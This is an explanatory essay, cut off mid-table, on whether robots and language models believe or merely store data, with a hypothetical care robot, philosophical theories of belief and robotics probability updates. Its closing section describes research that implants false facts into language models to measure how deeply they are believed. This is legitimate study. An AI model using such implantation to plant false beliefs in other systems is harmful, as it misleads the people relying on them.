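# Whether robots can have beliefs and reasons or only stored data, and what their explanations show

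## What believing adds to storing

Belief, as philosophers use the word, is the attitude of taking something to be true. People believe that they have heads, that it is raining or that a cup is on the desk, mostly without thinking about it. Whether a machine can believe anything, or can only hold data that people find useful, is an old question in the philosophy of mind. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) note in *Belief* that the classic literature discussed it using the examples of thermostats and chess-playing computers. Engineers now build chatbots and many robot controllers from language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text. These machines are harder cases because they answer in full sentences and offer reasons for their answers.

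A hypothetical home-care robot looks after a woman called Ana, and its memory holds the sentence "Ana is allergic to penicillin". Ana finds an amoxicillin tablet in a drawer and asks whether she may take it. The robot advises her not to, and adds that amoxicillin is a penicillin and that she is allergic to penicillin. It is right about the drug, which Britain's National Health Service (NHS) classes as a penicillin antibiotic in *About amoxicillin*. In *Who can and cannot take amoxicillin*, the NHS asks anyone who has ever had an allergic reaction to penicillin to tell a doctor before starting the drug.

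The same sentence could sit on a sheet of paper in a filing cabinet, where it does nothing until someone opens the drawer. In a searchable database it comes up when somebody types "Ana" or "penicillin", but a search for "amoxicillin" misses it unless a programmer has linked the drug to its family. A nurse who has read the sentence makes the link unprompted. She takes the tablet away and looks through Ana's other prescriptions, and if an allergy clinic later finds that Ana tolerates penicillin, she stops warning Ana and has the chart changed. The robot did more than the database, because it combined two pieces of information into advice that nobody had typed in. One good answer doesn't show how much of the nurse's other behavior it shares.

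### Records, beliefs and reasons

All four hold the same proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. A stored record is a physical state of a system from which somebody can read a proposition, such as ink on paper, charge in a memory chip, or perhaps a pattern of numbers inside a neural network. The cabinet and the robot both have a record. A belief is a state of taking the proposition to be true, and it is only one of the attitudes a person can have toward it. Ana's daughter may fear that Ana is allergic, while her doctor doubts it.

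The nurse still holds her belief when she is thinking about something else. Philosophers call a belief occurrent while it is at the front of the mind, as hers is when she sees the tablet, and standing (or dispositional) when she holds it without thinking of it, such as while asleep. People also have tacit beliefs, which they have never considered or put into words. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes, it seems natural to say, that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on endlessly, and nobody supposes that the brain holds a separate entry for each. A common proposal is that a tacit belief is one that its holder could quickly derive from explicitly stored beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that quickness comes in degrees, so the proposal leaves no sharp line between what a person tacitly believes and what they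 would merely work out if pressed. The robot raises the same difficulty, because nobody typed in "Ana should avoid this tablet" and the robot derived it in a moment.

A standing belief is much like a stored record, since both can go unused until they are needed. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. When Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, reads "53rd Street" and walks there. Another visitor, Inga, remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that if Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, then Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. An opponent can reply that Otto believes only that the address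 is in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers answer that this adds a pointless step to every explanation of what Otto does, much like explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

Their conditions are fairly demanding. Otto rarely acts on such matters without consulting the notebook, he can get at the information easily, and he endorses what he reads automatically. He also endorsed it when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that belief requires this. On this account the filing cabinet has no beliefs, and neither does the notebook, since the belief is Otto's. For the robot, too, it makes no difference in itself whether the sentence about Ana sits in a text file, on a distant server or in the weights of a network. "What makes some information count as a belief is the role it plays", Clark and Chalmers write, and information can play that role only in a system that uses it.

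The word "reason" needs the same care because it has two senses that can be confused within a single sentence. It can mean a fact that counts in favour of something, or the consideration that leads somebody to act or believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who brings in a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which counts in its favour, and an honest minister may act for that reason. A corrupt minister may bring in the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in obesity still counts in favour of the tax, but it is not why she acts. The philosopher Derek Parfit describes a man about to jump into a canal who has not noticed that it is frozen. The ice is a reason against jumping, but it has no influence on him.

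The same distinction applies to belief. Epistemologists separate the good reasons a person has for a belief from the reason for which the person holds it. They call the relation between a belief and the reason for which it is held basing, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*. Suppose a cautious manufacturer had built Ana's robot to advise against every tablet anyone asks about, and to look up a suitable justification afterwards. The robot would print the same words about amoxicillin, and the fact it cited would still count against the tablet, but that fact would have played no part in producing the advice. Philosophers and psychologists call such a reason a rationalisation.

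### Williams's five features of belief

In *Deciding to Believe* (1970), the English philosopher Bernard Williams gave a fuller account of what separates the nurse from the cabinet. He set aside religious and moral conviction and asked about plain factual belief, such as the belief that it is raining. He named five features of such belief, but warned that the list was not very accurate and that each item was open to dispute.

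Beliefs, he says, aim at truth. A belief can be false, unlike a habit, and a person who recognises that a belief of theirs is false has thereby abandoned it. This is why "I believe that it is raining but it is not raining" sounds absurd whoever says it, although "Jones believes that it is raining but it is not" makes sense. The robot's record is also true or false, but its memory can hold both "Ana is allergic to penicillin" and the denial of that sentence, and whether discovering the error removes either one depends on the program.

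Williams argued from this feature that nobody can take up a belief at will. If I could acquire a belief whenever I liked, true or not, and knew that I had done so, I could not afterwards regard it as something I take to be true. This distinguishes believing from storing, since a database stores whatever anyone types into it. Williams allowed that a hypnotist or a drug might produce a belief, and an engineer who writes a false sentence into a robot's memory is doing roughly what the hypnotist does.

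The simplest way to express a belief is to assert the proposition itself. Someone who thinks it is raining says "it's raining"; "I believe it's raining" usually signals some doubt. Animals don't assert anything, and Williams thought that people ascribe beliefs to them only in an impoverished and partly conventional sense. When a rabbit flees from a fox mask, it is hard to know even how to settle whether it took the mask for a fox or just for a predator. Unlike the rabbit, the robot produces the words "Ana is allergic to penicillin", so its output determines the wording of any belief ascribed to it, though not yet what the words mean to it.

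People also hold many beliefs that they never express, and they sometimes try to mislead others by asserting what they do not believe. Williams concluded that belief is an inner state that a person's assertions may represent or misrepresent. The robot would have this feature if it could deliberately tell Ana's daughter that Ana has no allergies while still guarding Ana against penicillin.

Williams held that beliefs can rest on evidence, meaning that a person can believe one thing because they believe another. The "because" is causal, and if they lost the second belief they would, other things being equal, lose the first. Not every belief can rest on another, or the chain would never start; perceptual beliefs are his main exception. For the robot, the corresponding question is whether the warning would stop if someone deleted the entry that classes amoxicillin as a penicillin.

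Finally, beliefs explain action only together with what Williams called projects, meaning what a person is trying to do. A man who strides onto a bridge shows that he believes it is safe, but only if he wants to stay out of the river. Likewise, we have to assume that the robot's task is to keep Ana safe before we can take its refusal to fetch the tablet as a sign that it treats her as allergic, since a robot whose task was to conserve tablets would also refuse.

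Williams then considered a machine that gathers information through sensors, prints out messages, and has a device that separates what it puts forward as true from what it merely supposes for the sake of argument. It has, more or less, three of the five features: its states are true or false, it produces something like assertions, and some of its states are based on others through a process at least something like inference. Williams nevertheless denied that these states, which he called "B-states", are beliefs, because the machine cannot be insincere. Its printouts come directly from its inner states, so if the two ever disagree, something has broken. Full-blown belief, he argued, requires being able to keep quiet about what one believes or to say something else, and so in a sense requires a will.

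Williams also claimed that the machine can *know* things, such as when the aircraft leaves or where somebody left something. Philosophers have usually treated knowledge as belief that meets further conditions, chiefly truth and good reasons. Williams thought they had been misled by thinking like an examiner, who already has the answer and is checking whether the candidate really knows it. Outside the examination room, people mostly look for someone who can tell them what they do not know. Williams imagines a woman in a secret affair who runs in and says of her husband, "He knows". Her lover asks whether the husband has good reasons for what he thinks, and she answers that he probably heard it from the gossip next door. It would be absurd for the lover to conclude that the husband does not know. She means that her husband has found out, which is to say that he has acquired a true belief through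 a chain of information that starts somewhere near the facts. A B-state can have that sort of history too. On this view, a simple version of Ana's robot, with a correct record copied from her hospital file, knows that she is allergic to penicillin even though the robot does not believe it.

Williams's argument against machine belief is less secure than his argument for machine knowledge. A nurse might be so candid that she could not lie if she tried, but it would be odd to conclude that she believes nothing. Williams could answer that she still decides whether to speak, but then his argument depends on her ability to stay silent, and lying is not essential. His verdict also does not cover every machine. He described one with a fixed path from state to printout and added that people might properly ascribe beliefs to some other machine. A language model has no such fixed path, since the same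 model will write a sentence or its denial depending on its instructions. Determining whether that is insincerity or only a more complicated printout takes evidence that nobody had in 1970.

### Three theories, and three questions about the robot

Williams's list describes how beliefs behave without settling what a belief consists in. Philosophers give three main answers.

Representationalists hold that a believer has an inner state that represents the proposition and plays the right part in thought and action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief gives the example of a robot with a machine-language sentence for "the chemical formula for water is H2O" in its memory. The sentence must also be ready for use in inference and planning. On this view, Ana's robot would believe that she is allergic if its record, or another inner state with that content, played this part in its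 inference and planning.

Dispositionalists judge whether a system has a belief by the overall pattern of what it tends to do. Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, compares a belief to a personality trait such as extraversion, which is a tendency to act and react in certain ways, whatever brain structure lies behind it. His own version also counts tendencies to think and feel, such as surprise on finding that one was wrong, so a robot that only behaved as a believer would be at best a borderline case.

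Interpretationists hold that a system believes whatever the best rational interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are the best-known interpretationists. Dennett accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs if an observer could predict its moves simply and fairly accurately by attributing to it a desire to protect its queen, without working through its program.

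Schwitzgebel has an example close to Ana's that shows why the choice matters. A nursing robot leaves some pills in a drawer, and someone moves them while it is away. At pill time it rolls to the old drawer. We would naturally say that the robot thinks the pills are still there, and that description predicts where it will go. For an interpretationist, belief is just a wide enough pattern of such successful predictions, whereas a representationalist will want to know what inside the robot sent it to the drawer. For a long time, only people whose theories demanded little inner structure had reason to count a thermostat or a chess program as a believer. Mandelbaum and Ballarini argue that language models have unsettled this division, since a system that represents the world in a sufficiently complex way might satisfy stricter theories as well.

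Three questions need separate answers. The first is whether the robot believes that Ana is allergic to penicillin. The second is why it holds that she should avoid the tablet: for the reason it gives, for another reason, or for none. The third, for Ana, is whether to take the robot's advice.

Whether something has beliefs, whether it has reasons and whether people should rely on it are separate questions. A medical bracelet engraved "penicillin allergy" has no beliefs or reasons, yet an ambulance crew should act on it. A nurse may believe that her patient Ana is allergic to penicillin because she read it on a chart, and still be a poor source of advice because the chart belonged to another patient. If Ana does have the allergy, a robot that warns her against every tablet gives her correct advice about amoxicillin and a correct reason for it, but she would be unwise to consult it about her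 blood-pressure pills.

Ana needs a source that knows what she does not, which is what Williams said people ordinarily want from one another. An accurate record and a working search may be enough to answer a question that somebody foresaw. But her next question may be about a tablet with an unfamiliar brand name, or may come the week after a clinic has corrected her file. The answer will then depend on what the robot does with the sentence it has stored.

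## How machines store facts, and which of them engineers call beliefs

Ana's robot could store the fact that she has an allergy in at least four ways. Its engineers might write a sentence into a knowledge base, give the fact a probability, enter it in the "belief base" of a planning program, or rely on a language model. In the first three cases, engineers routinely speak of the machine's beliefs, and the word has a different exact meaning in each. People still disagree about whether the word fits language models.

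### Sentences and questions

A knowledge base is a store of sentences in a formal language, together with a program that uses them to answer questions. The TELL operation gives the program a new sentence, and the ASK operation checks whether the program holds a particular sentence.

Rapaport (2014), answering a reader on the website AskPhilosophers, considers saying that a computer believes a true proposition if its database contains a representation of it. The computer would be justified in that belief if it had deduced the proposition from axioms in the same database. It could also believe that it believes the proposition, by storing a second sentence that records the presence of the first. This standard for belief is very easy to meet, since a hospital database would meet it once a clerk correctly entered Ana's allergy.

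Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, go by the answers instead. Their "belief machine" consists of a set of possible states, a starting state and two functions. TELL takes the current state and a sentence, and gives the state that the machine enters next. ASK takes a state and a sentence, and gives "yes" or "no". The machine's beliefs in a state S are by definition all the sentences φ to which ASK gives "yes":

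B·S = {φ | ASK(S, φ) = yes}

The definition does not specify how the machine stores its information, which could be in diagrams or procedures as well as sentences. ASK must always return an answer in a finite time. TELL can fail, because the machine may reject a sentence, and ASK will then keep returning "no" for that sentence.

A machine with no information about Ana answers "no" both to "Ana is allergic to penicillin" and to "Ana is not allergic to penicillin", because it believes neither. A carer who took the first "no" to mean that penicillin was safe for her could seriously harm her.

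What the machine believes also depends on how much inference ASK performs. Kaplan and Schubert describe an example machine that stores a list of clauses, each a simple statement or several joined by "or". It breaks a question into clauses and checks each one against the list. If ASK does no more than this, a machine that holds "Ana is allergic to penicillin" will answer "yes" to "Ana is allergic to penicillin or to aspirin", because one stored clause implies it. It will answer "no" to "Ana is allergic to amoxicillin", even with "amoxicillin is a penicillin" on the list, because that answer requires combining two entries. A machine with the same list whose ASK can combine entries would answer "yes", so on this definition the two machines have different beliefs even though they store the same records.

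### A number for an open door

A robot that moves around a flat can't simply store what its sensors report, because sensors are often wrong. Instead, it can keep a probability for each way things might be, and roboticists call this set of probabilities a "belief". A lecture in the CEI Lab's course on fast robots defines a robot's belief as the probability distribution over the state of its environment, given all its past sensor measurements and controls (the commands it has carried out). The University of Washington's robotics teaching uses the word the same way.

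The University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 03* gives the example of a robot facing a door that is either open or closed. The robot has no information yet, so it starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. Its unreliable camera reports "open" with probability 0.6 if the door is open and 0.2 if the door is closed. The robot does nothing, and the camera reports "open".

The robot uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities when the camera reports "open". It multiplies the starting probability of each door state by the probability of getting that report in that state. For an open door this gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and for a closed one 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The updated probabilities must add up to 1, so the robot divides each result by their total, 0.4, to get 0.75 for open and 0.25 for closed. If the camera had reported "closed", the same procedure would have lowered the probability of an open door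 to a third.

Actions change the numbers too. Suppose the robot now pushes the door. A push opens a closed door with probability 0.8 and leaves an open door open. Before the camera takes another reading, the probability that the door is open has already risen to 0.75 + (0.8 × 0.25) = 0.95. If the camera then reports "open" again, the robot compares 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 with 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and the probability rises to about 0.98. One formula covers both steps:

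bel(xₜ) = η · p(zₜ | xₜ) · Σ p(xₜ | uₜ, xₜ₋₁) · bel(xₜ₋₁)

Here x is the state of the door, u is the robot's action and z is the camera's reading. The sum runs over the states the door might have been in a moment earlier, and η is the factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The robot needs to keep only the latest numbers. The CEI Lab's lecture assumes, as is usual, that the present state is enough to predict the next measurement, so earlier readings add nothing. This saves a lot of memory but discards the history of the belief. A robot that reached 0.75 through its camera and a robot whose programmer typed in 0.75 are in the same state, and the number alone doesn't show why either robot holds it. The robot also can't represent any possibility its designers left out. If they allowed only for "open" and "closed", it can't come to believe that someone has taken the door off its hinges.

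Philosophers measure confidence on the same scale. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person who thinks a restaurant is three times more likely to be open than closed has a degree of belief of 0.75, and on the standard approach should pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is open. But a high degree of belief may not amount to plain belief. Someone may be 99.99 per cent confident that her ticket in a fair lottery will lose and still treat the question as open, yet believe outright that her son is at school, even though she is less confident of that. If this is reasonable, no threshold will turn the robot's probabilities into ordinary beliefs. Its engineers don't need a threshold for belief, because they can set a different threshold for each action. A probability of 0.75 may be enough for the robot to roll slowly towards the door, while a 5 per cent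 chance that Ana is allergic could be enough for it to withhold a tablet.

### Entries that start plans

Programmers deliberately took the vocabulary of belief-desire-intention agents from philosophy, mainly from Michael Bratman's work on planning. Such an agent keeps a belief base (what it currently treats as true), a set of goals, and the plans it has committed to. In AgentSpeak, a language for writing these agents that Anand Rao introduced in 1996, a belief is a short formula such as *allergic(ana, penicillin)*. Jason, a widely used version of the language, labels each belief with its source, which may be the agent's sensors, another agent or the agent's own program. On each cycle, Jason adds new sensor reports and removes old ones that no longer hold. Beliefs that come from the agent's own program stay until a plan deletes them.

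A record in a knowledge base has no effect until a query retrieves it, whereas a new entry in a belief base can start a plan. When *allergic(ana, penicillin)* arrives from the hospital's computer, the agent can immediately start a plan to check Ana's drawer. This is closer to what the nurse did when she took the tablet away unprompted, and to Williams's point that beliefs explain action only alongside what a person is trying to do. The source label also keeps some of the information that the door robot discards, and the agent can use it to explain itself. But the entry affects only the plans and rules that mention it. If the programmer wrote a plan for tablets labelled "penicillin" and forgot amoxicillin, the agent will leave the amoxicillin in the drawer.

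### Weights and the text in front of them

A language model stores facts in billions of numbers called weights, which determine how strongly the units of its network affect one another. Its builders adjust the weights by training the model on a huge amount of text, and the weights normally stay fixed afterward. When someone enters text, the network produces a probability for every word or part of a word that might come next. A fact such as "amoxicillin is a penicillin" is spread over many weights that also contribute to other facts, rather than kept in a list of sentences that an engineer could print out. Researchers have still found ways to edit or implant particular facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some philosophers think networks of this general type represent things without any sentence-like structure, and suspect that human minds do the same.

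Ana's allergy would not be in the weights, because the model's builders had never heard of her. The robot's software has to copy her record into the text that the model receives with her question, and the model can use the record only while it remains in that text. The robot's advice about the tablet would therefore combine a fact about Ana from the text with a fact about amoxicillin from the weights.

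Kaplan and Schubert's definition is hard to apply to a chatbot. Their ASK always gives the same answer to the same sentence in the same state, and asking doesn't change the state. A chatbot usually picks its next word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time, and rewording the question can also change the answer. Each question and answer also becomes part of the text the model responds to next. To list the sentences a language model answers yes to, one must first choose the wording, the preceding text and how to treat the randomness.

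A language model's probabilities describe how a text is likely to continue, so they are not beliefs in the roboticist's sense either. If a model gives the word "yes" a probability of 0.75 after the question "Is the door open?", only separate testing can show whether that figure also tracks how likely the door is to be open.

The range of questions language models can answer is a reason to use the word "belief" anyway. *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, a paper from February 2026, contrasts them with the chess computer that Dennett was willing to credit with beliefs. The chess computer's "beliefs" concern a single game, and it can draw conclusions from them only within that game, whereas a language model has a far larger repertoire of belief-like states. The door robot, with its one proposition, is even narrower. But a wide range of answers could come from a wide range of beliefs or from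 great skill at producing answers on demand, and philosophers faced a version of this problem long before language models existed.

### Consequences that nobody stored

Nobody told Ana's robot that she is allergic to amoxicillin, but suppose it holds "Ana is allergic to penicillin" and "amoxicillin is a penicillin". Before Ana finds the tablet, does the robot already believe that she is allergic to amoxicillin?

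On a literal reading of representationalism, a machine believes a fact only if it has stored a representation of it. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, notes that the theory's leading defenders do seem to take stored representation rather literally. But on that reading, people would lack most of the beliefs they seem to have. In Dennett's example, readers agree they believed all along that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, although hardly any of them had ever thought of it.

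Schwitzgebel, who rejects representationalism, estimates the scale of the difficulty in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025). In his example, Cynthia has four bottles of Lucky Lager in the door of her fridge. She believes that there are at least three cheap beers in the kitchen, that there are about four bottles in the usual place, and so on. If such beliefs can vary along nine dimensions, such as price, brand and location, with ten values for each, she has a billion of them. Storing even one in a hundred would require ten million separate representations.

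From the 1970s on, philosophers including Dennett and William Lycan approached the problem through tacit belief and the test of quick derivation. By that test, if the robot can quickly derive the conclusion about amoxicillin from what it holds about penicillin, it tacitly believes that conclusion. Kaplan and Schubert similarly designed ASK to cover only the inferences that a believer makes automatically. Somebody who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs clearly also believes that Fido is a dog. Most people who can say whether 12 is prime will insist that they knew the answer all along, but will say that they came to know the answer for 97 only by working it out. The amoxicillin inference seems closer to the Fido case than to the 97 case, since the robot only has to apply what it holds about a group to a member of that group.

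However, being able to reach an answer quickly is not enough to count as already believing it. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can work out in a second or two that 112 is not divisible by 3, but, as Schwitzgebel points out, it seems wrong to say that they believed it before they did the sum. They were only disposed to believe it. In 1994 the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe. A nurse who knows that Ana is allergic to penicillin has a dispositional belief about the allergy even while asleep. A colleague who has not yet opened Ana's chart has only a disposition to believe it, since she will believe it as soon as she reads the entry.

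Testing for tacit belief by how quickly a fact can be derived works even less well for computers than for people. A processor can take a thousandth of a second to finish a derivation that would take a person all afternoon, so under this test a pocket calculator would have a belief about every sum it can do. Contradictory records are also a problem, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, often in very few steps. A robot that held both "Ana is allergic to penicillin" and its denial might therefore tacitly believe anything.

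An engineer might limit the robot's reasoning by steps instead of seconds. Suppose its ASK can combine two stored facts but can't use the result in a further step. The robot also stores "co-amoxiclav contains amoxicillin". It answers yes when asked whether Ana is allergic to amoxicillin, but no when asked about co-amoxiclav, because that would take a second step. Now somebody TELLs it that Ana is allergic to amoxicillin. Judging by its answers, it already believed this, yet it starts answering yes about co-amoxiclav too. Kaplan and Schubert set conditions under which one agent can safely predict another's beliefs by running the same reasoning itself. One is that TELLing a machine something it already believes should leave its beliefs unchanged. The robot breaks this rule, which suggests that it was only disposed to believe the conclusion about amoxicillin. But the rule is too strict as a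 general test of belief, because people break it constantly. Reminding a nurse of something she knows well can make her notice a consequence she had missed.

Audi's distinction between dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe was central to a 2024 exchange in the journal *Philosophy and Technology*. *Can AI Know?* (2024) starts from the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified belief that is true, and not true merely by luck. That analysis does not require conscious experience, so its supporters must either accept that an AI system without any experience might know things or change the analysis. The argument depends on such a system having beliefs, which is the subject of Carter's commentary, *Can AI Believe?* (2024). Ocean Cangelosi's reply, *Believing Bots* (2024), argues that AI systems can have dispositional beliefs of a kind fit for knowledge, and not mere dispositions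 to believe. Cangelosi compares them to certain human beliefs that come from perception or from manipulation.

That comparison supports attributing some beliefs to the robot more strongly than others. A person who was talked or tricked into a belief still has it, even though they didn't arrive at it by inquiry. So the fact that a clerk typed "Ana is allergic to penicillin" into the robot's memory doesn't prove that the robot lacks that belief. The conclusion about amoxicillin is different, because neither a sensor nor a clerk put it there. Williams allowed that machines could have knowledge without belief, so he could have said that the robot knows about the penicillin allergy without settling whether it believes it.

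How information affects a robot's behavior when nobody asks about it is a better guide to tacit belief than speed. Schwitzgebel credits Cynthia with all those beliefs about her beer because she would readily agree to them, would be surprised to learn that they were false, and implicitly relies on them when she acts. One robot might connect amoxicillin with Ana's allergy only when she holds up the tablet and asks. Another might leave amoxicillin out whenever it packs her medicine for a trip, without ever forming a sentence about the allergy. There is more reason to credit the second robot with a tacit belief. A language model does nothing until it receives text, so the test is whether the allergy affects its answers to requests that don't mention allergies, such as a request for a packing list.

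The form of storage also matters because some forms leave less to derive. A robot with a floor plan of Ana's flat doesn't need separate entries for the distances from the bed to the door and to the sink. Moving the bed on the plan changes all its distances at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a theory in which human beliefs are also map-like, which may avoid the problem of countless stored sentences. But maps are poor at representing indefinite information. A map has to show a definite number of lakes in definite places, so it can't just say that there are some lakes east of the mountain, as a sentence can. It is just as hard to draw the possibility that Ana is allergic to something in the drawer.

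Some apparent beliefs are neither stored nor quickly derivable from what is stored. The Encyclopedia repeats the example of a chess program whose many separate strategies lead it to bring its queen out early in almost every game, although it contains no instruction to do so and none that quickly implies it. Representationalists who count such a pattern as a belief have nearly given up their theory, because they are then attributing the belief on the basis of behaviour alone.

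Schwitzgebel's last complaint is that the division between stored and tacit beliefs serves no purpose. No evidence from cognitive science shows whether Cynthia stores "there's beer in the fridge" and derives the belief about the Lucky Lager, or the reverse, and he doubts that anyone could find out with present methods. The complaint is sound for people but not for a knowledge base, because an engineer can print the list of stored sentences and check it. It largely holds for a language model, which has no such list.

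### Otto's notebook and the hospital's database

Tacit beliefs seem to be beliefs without a record. Clark and Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* compares Otto's notebook with Inga's memory of the museum's address. The notebook is a record outside anyone's head, yet it seems to be part of a belief. Summaries of the paper usually label its four conditions for such a record constancy, accessibility, automatic endorsement and prior endorsement.

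Clark and Chalmers also point out that outside parts of this kind affect what a person does. If someone secretly changed "53rd Street" to "51st Street" in Otto's notebook, his brain would be unchanged, but he would walk to the wrong place. *The Extended Mind* contrasts such parts with outside facts that only fix what a person's words refer to, such as the chemical make-up of the local water, which could change without any visible effect on behaviour.

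Brie Gertler, a critic of the argument, separates two of its claims. The first is that equipment can be part of a person's thinking, as a calculator might be if she kept it clipped to her and used it all the time. The second, which Gertler finds more contentious, is that a particular belief can lie outside the brain. Someone could accept the first claim and still deny that the address in Otto's notebook is one of his beliefs.

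The main objection to counting the notebook's contents as beliefs is that far too much else would count as well. Orestis Palermos reports the worry, which critics call "cognitive bloat" or "knowledge bloat", that people would count as knowing the contents of trusted websites before looking them up. A reliable encyclopedia on a phone is always available and easy to search, and many owners trust it without question. Only the requirement of prior endorsement clearly excludes it, since its owner has never read most of it. Clark and Chalmers were least sure of that requirement, because a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever having endorsed it. Without the requirement, the encyclopedia's contents would count as beliefs, but keeping it would also exclude some beliefs inside the head.

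Palermos discusses a drastic solution called epistemic presentism. On this view, there are no dispositional beliefs and people believe things only in the present, so an unread web page does not count as a belief. The drawback is that a sleeping nurse believes nothing about her patients. The view would also remove one contrast between people and language models, because a model's inactivity between requests would no longer count against its having beliefs.

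Other philosophers object instead that the conditions demand too much. In *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, an online discussion in which the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa took part, one contributor uses the example of the Ames room, a distorted room that makes one of two twins look much larger than the other. A person looking in sees a difference in size but doesn't trust what they see, so people do not automatically endorse everything that their own minds supply. Aizawa takes a contributor called Daniel to be separating the conditions for memory from the conditions for belief. This distinction is useful for machines, because a record that a system retrieves but does not trust might well be part of its memory without being one of its beliefs.

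In a short story in Philosophy Now's *The Notebook*, Otto runs out of pages, and his nephew gives him a laptop with a program for looking things up. If Otto carries it everywhere, trusts it and has typed in every entry himself, the database counts as part of his mind as much as the notebook did. The hospital's database is a much weaker candidate for part of Ana's doctor's mind, because he opens it only during appointments, he may query an odd entry, and other people wrote most of it. Ana's robot might be a better candidate for part of Ana's mind. If she asked it about every tablet, always accepted the answer, and had told it about the allergy herself, Clark and Chalmers would have some reason to call the robot's record of the allergy one of her beliefs.

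In all these cases the believer is the person who uses the database. The conditions describe someone who consults a record and trusts it, and a database on its own has no such user. Applying them to the robot means treating its planning program as the user and the stored sentence as the notebook. If the planner reads Ana's record before every action, reaches it within milliseconds and always accepts it without checking, it meets the first three conditions more fully than Otto does. Meeting the third is unimpressive, though, if the programmers gave the planner no way to check anything. Prior endorsement is a harder test. A spreadsheet accepts whatever anyone types into it, but a machine whose TELL can reject a sentence has at least checked it before storing it.

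Such a check matters most when somebody changes the record. If an intruder changed Ana's entry overnight to "no known allergies", a planner that relied on its file without checking it would hand over the amoxicillin in the morning. The nurse would probably question the new entry, because she remembers the warning on the old chart and the rash that led to it.

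## Using and revising a fact

The nurse could question the altered entry because she could combine it with other things she knew about Ana. Many philosophers think this ability separates a belief from a record. On their view, information becomes a belief when its holder can combine it freely with their other beliefs and act on it for whatever purpose they have at the time. Combining beliefs also makes it possible to correct them, because the holder can notice when one conflicts with another.

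### Isolated information

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), the American philosopher Stephen Stich argued that people's minds hold a lot of information that they do not believe, in states he called subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief. The visual system uses small differences between the images in the two eyes to judge how far away a cup is, but the person reaching for the cup has no beliefs about those differences. Stich also imagined a speaker whose brain stores a rule of English grammar and applies it whenever she talks. She believes that if this rule holds, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She will not conclude that he is mistaken, because the stored rule cannot combine with her belief about him. She probably would if she had read the rule in a textbook and believed it.

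Stich identified two differences between beliefs and the subdoxastic states that help produce them. People can usually become aware of a belief and report it. Beliefs are also inferentially integrated, which means that almost any belief can combine with almost any other to support a conclusion. A subdoxastic state affects only a narrow range of beliefs. For example, the difference between the two eyes' images leads to a belief about distance and little else.

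Ana's robot could have both kinds of state. The program that controls its gripper may hold a figure for how slippery her drinking glass is and use it to decide how hard to squeeze. If the planning program cannot read that figure, the robot can't use it to suggest a cup with a handle when Ana's hands are shaking. Stich would call such a figure subdoxastic. The sentence about penicillin is a better candidate for a belief if the robot can combine it with other facts and act on the result. Suppose the robot has also stored that amoxicillin is a penicillin, that Ana's daughter has gone to collect Ana's amoxicillin prescription, and that the pharmacy closes at six, and it therefore telephones the pharmacy now. Awareness is harder to look for in a machine. The closest thing an engineer can easily check is whether the robot reports the information when asked.

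Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, made a related point about action in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). A rat that has been ill after eating a certain food will avoid it. A man who believes the food is poisonous may avoid it too, but he may also keep it away from his children, give it to an enemy or, if he wants to die, eat it. His belief can serve any of these aims, whereas the rat's state leads only to avoidance. A robot with a single rule against fetching penicillin for Ana is like the rat. A robot that believed she was allergic might also refuse to fetch it, but it might order her a medical bracelet or tell a paramedic as well.

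Under Evans's generality constraint, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), anyone who can think that one thing has a certain property must also be able to think that it has any other property they have a conception of, and that other things they can think about have the first property. For Evans, thinking that Ana is allergic to penicillin uses two separate abilities, one for thinking about Ana and one for thinking about being allergic to penicillin, and each must be available for other thoughts. If the robot can think that Ana is allergic to penicillin and that her daughter has asthma, it must also be able to consider whether the daughter is allergic to penicillin and whether Ana has asthma. A pill dispenser might have a lock that closes when someone loads penicillin into Ana's tray. Its designers could label the lock "Ana is allergic to penicillin", but no part of the lock stands for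 Ana in a way that could be used in a different thought.

A language model can write all of these recombinations, but this does not show that it meets Evans's constraint. The constraint concerns thoughts, and a system could produce the sentences without using any common ability. A more demanding test is to give the model a fact in one form and check whether it affects answers to questions only indirectly related to it.

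### Implanting false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of this kind in *Believe It or Not*. They put false facts into language models and measured "belief depth", or how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. Using false facts helped them trace where a model's answer came from. A model could have picked up the right temperature for baking a cake anywhere, but if it designs an oven around a wrong temperature that only the researchers supplied, the number almost certainly came from them.

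The researchers used 24 false facts at four levels of plausibility. Two of the levels depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends.

| Grade | Facts | Example of a false fact |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |
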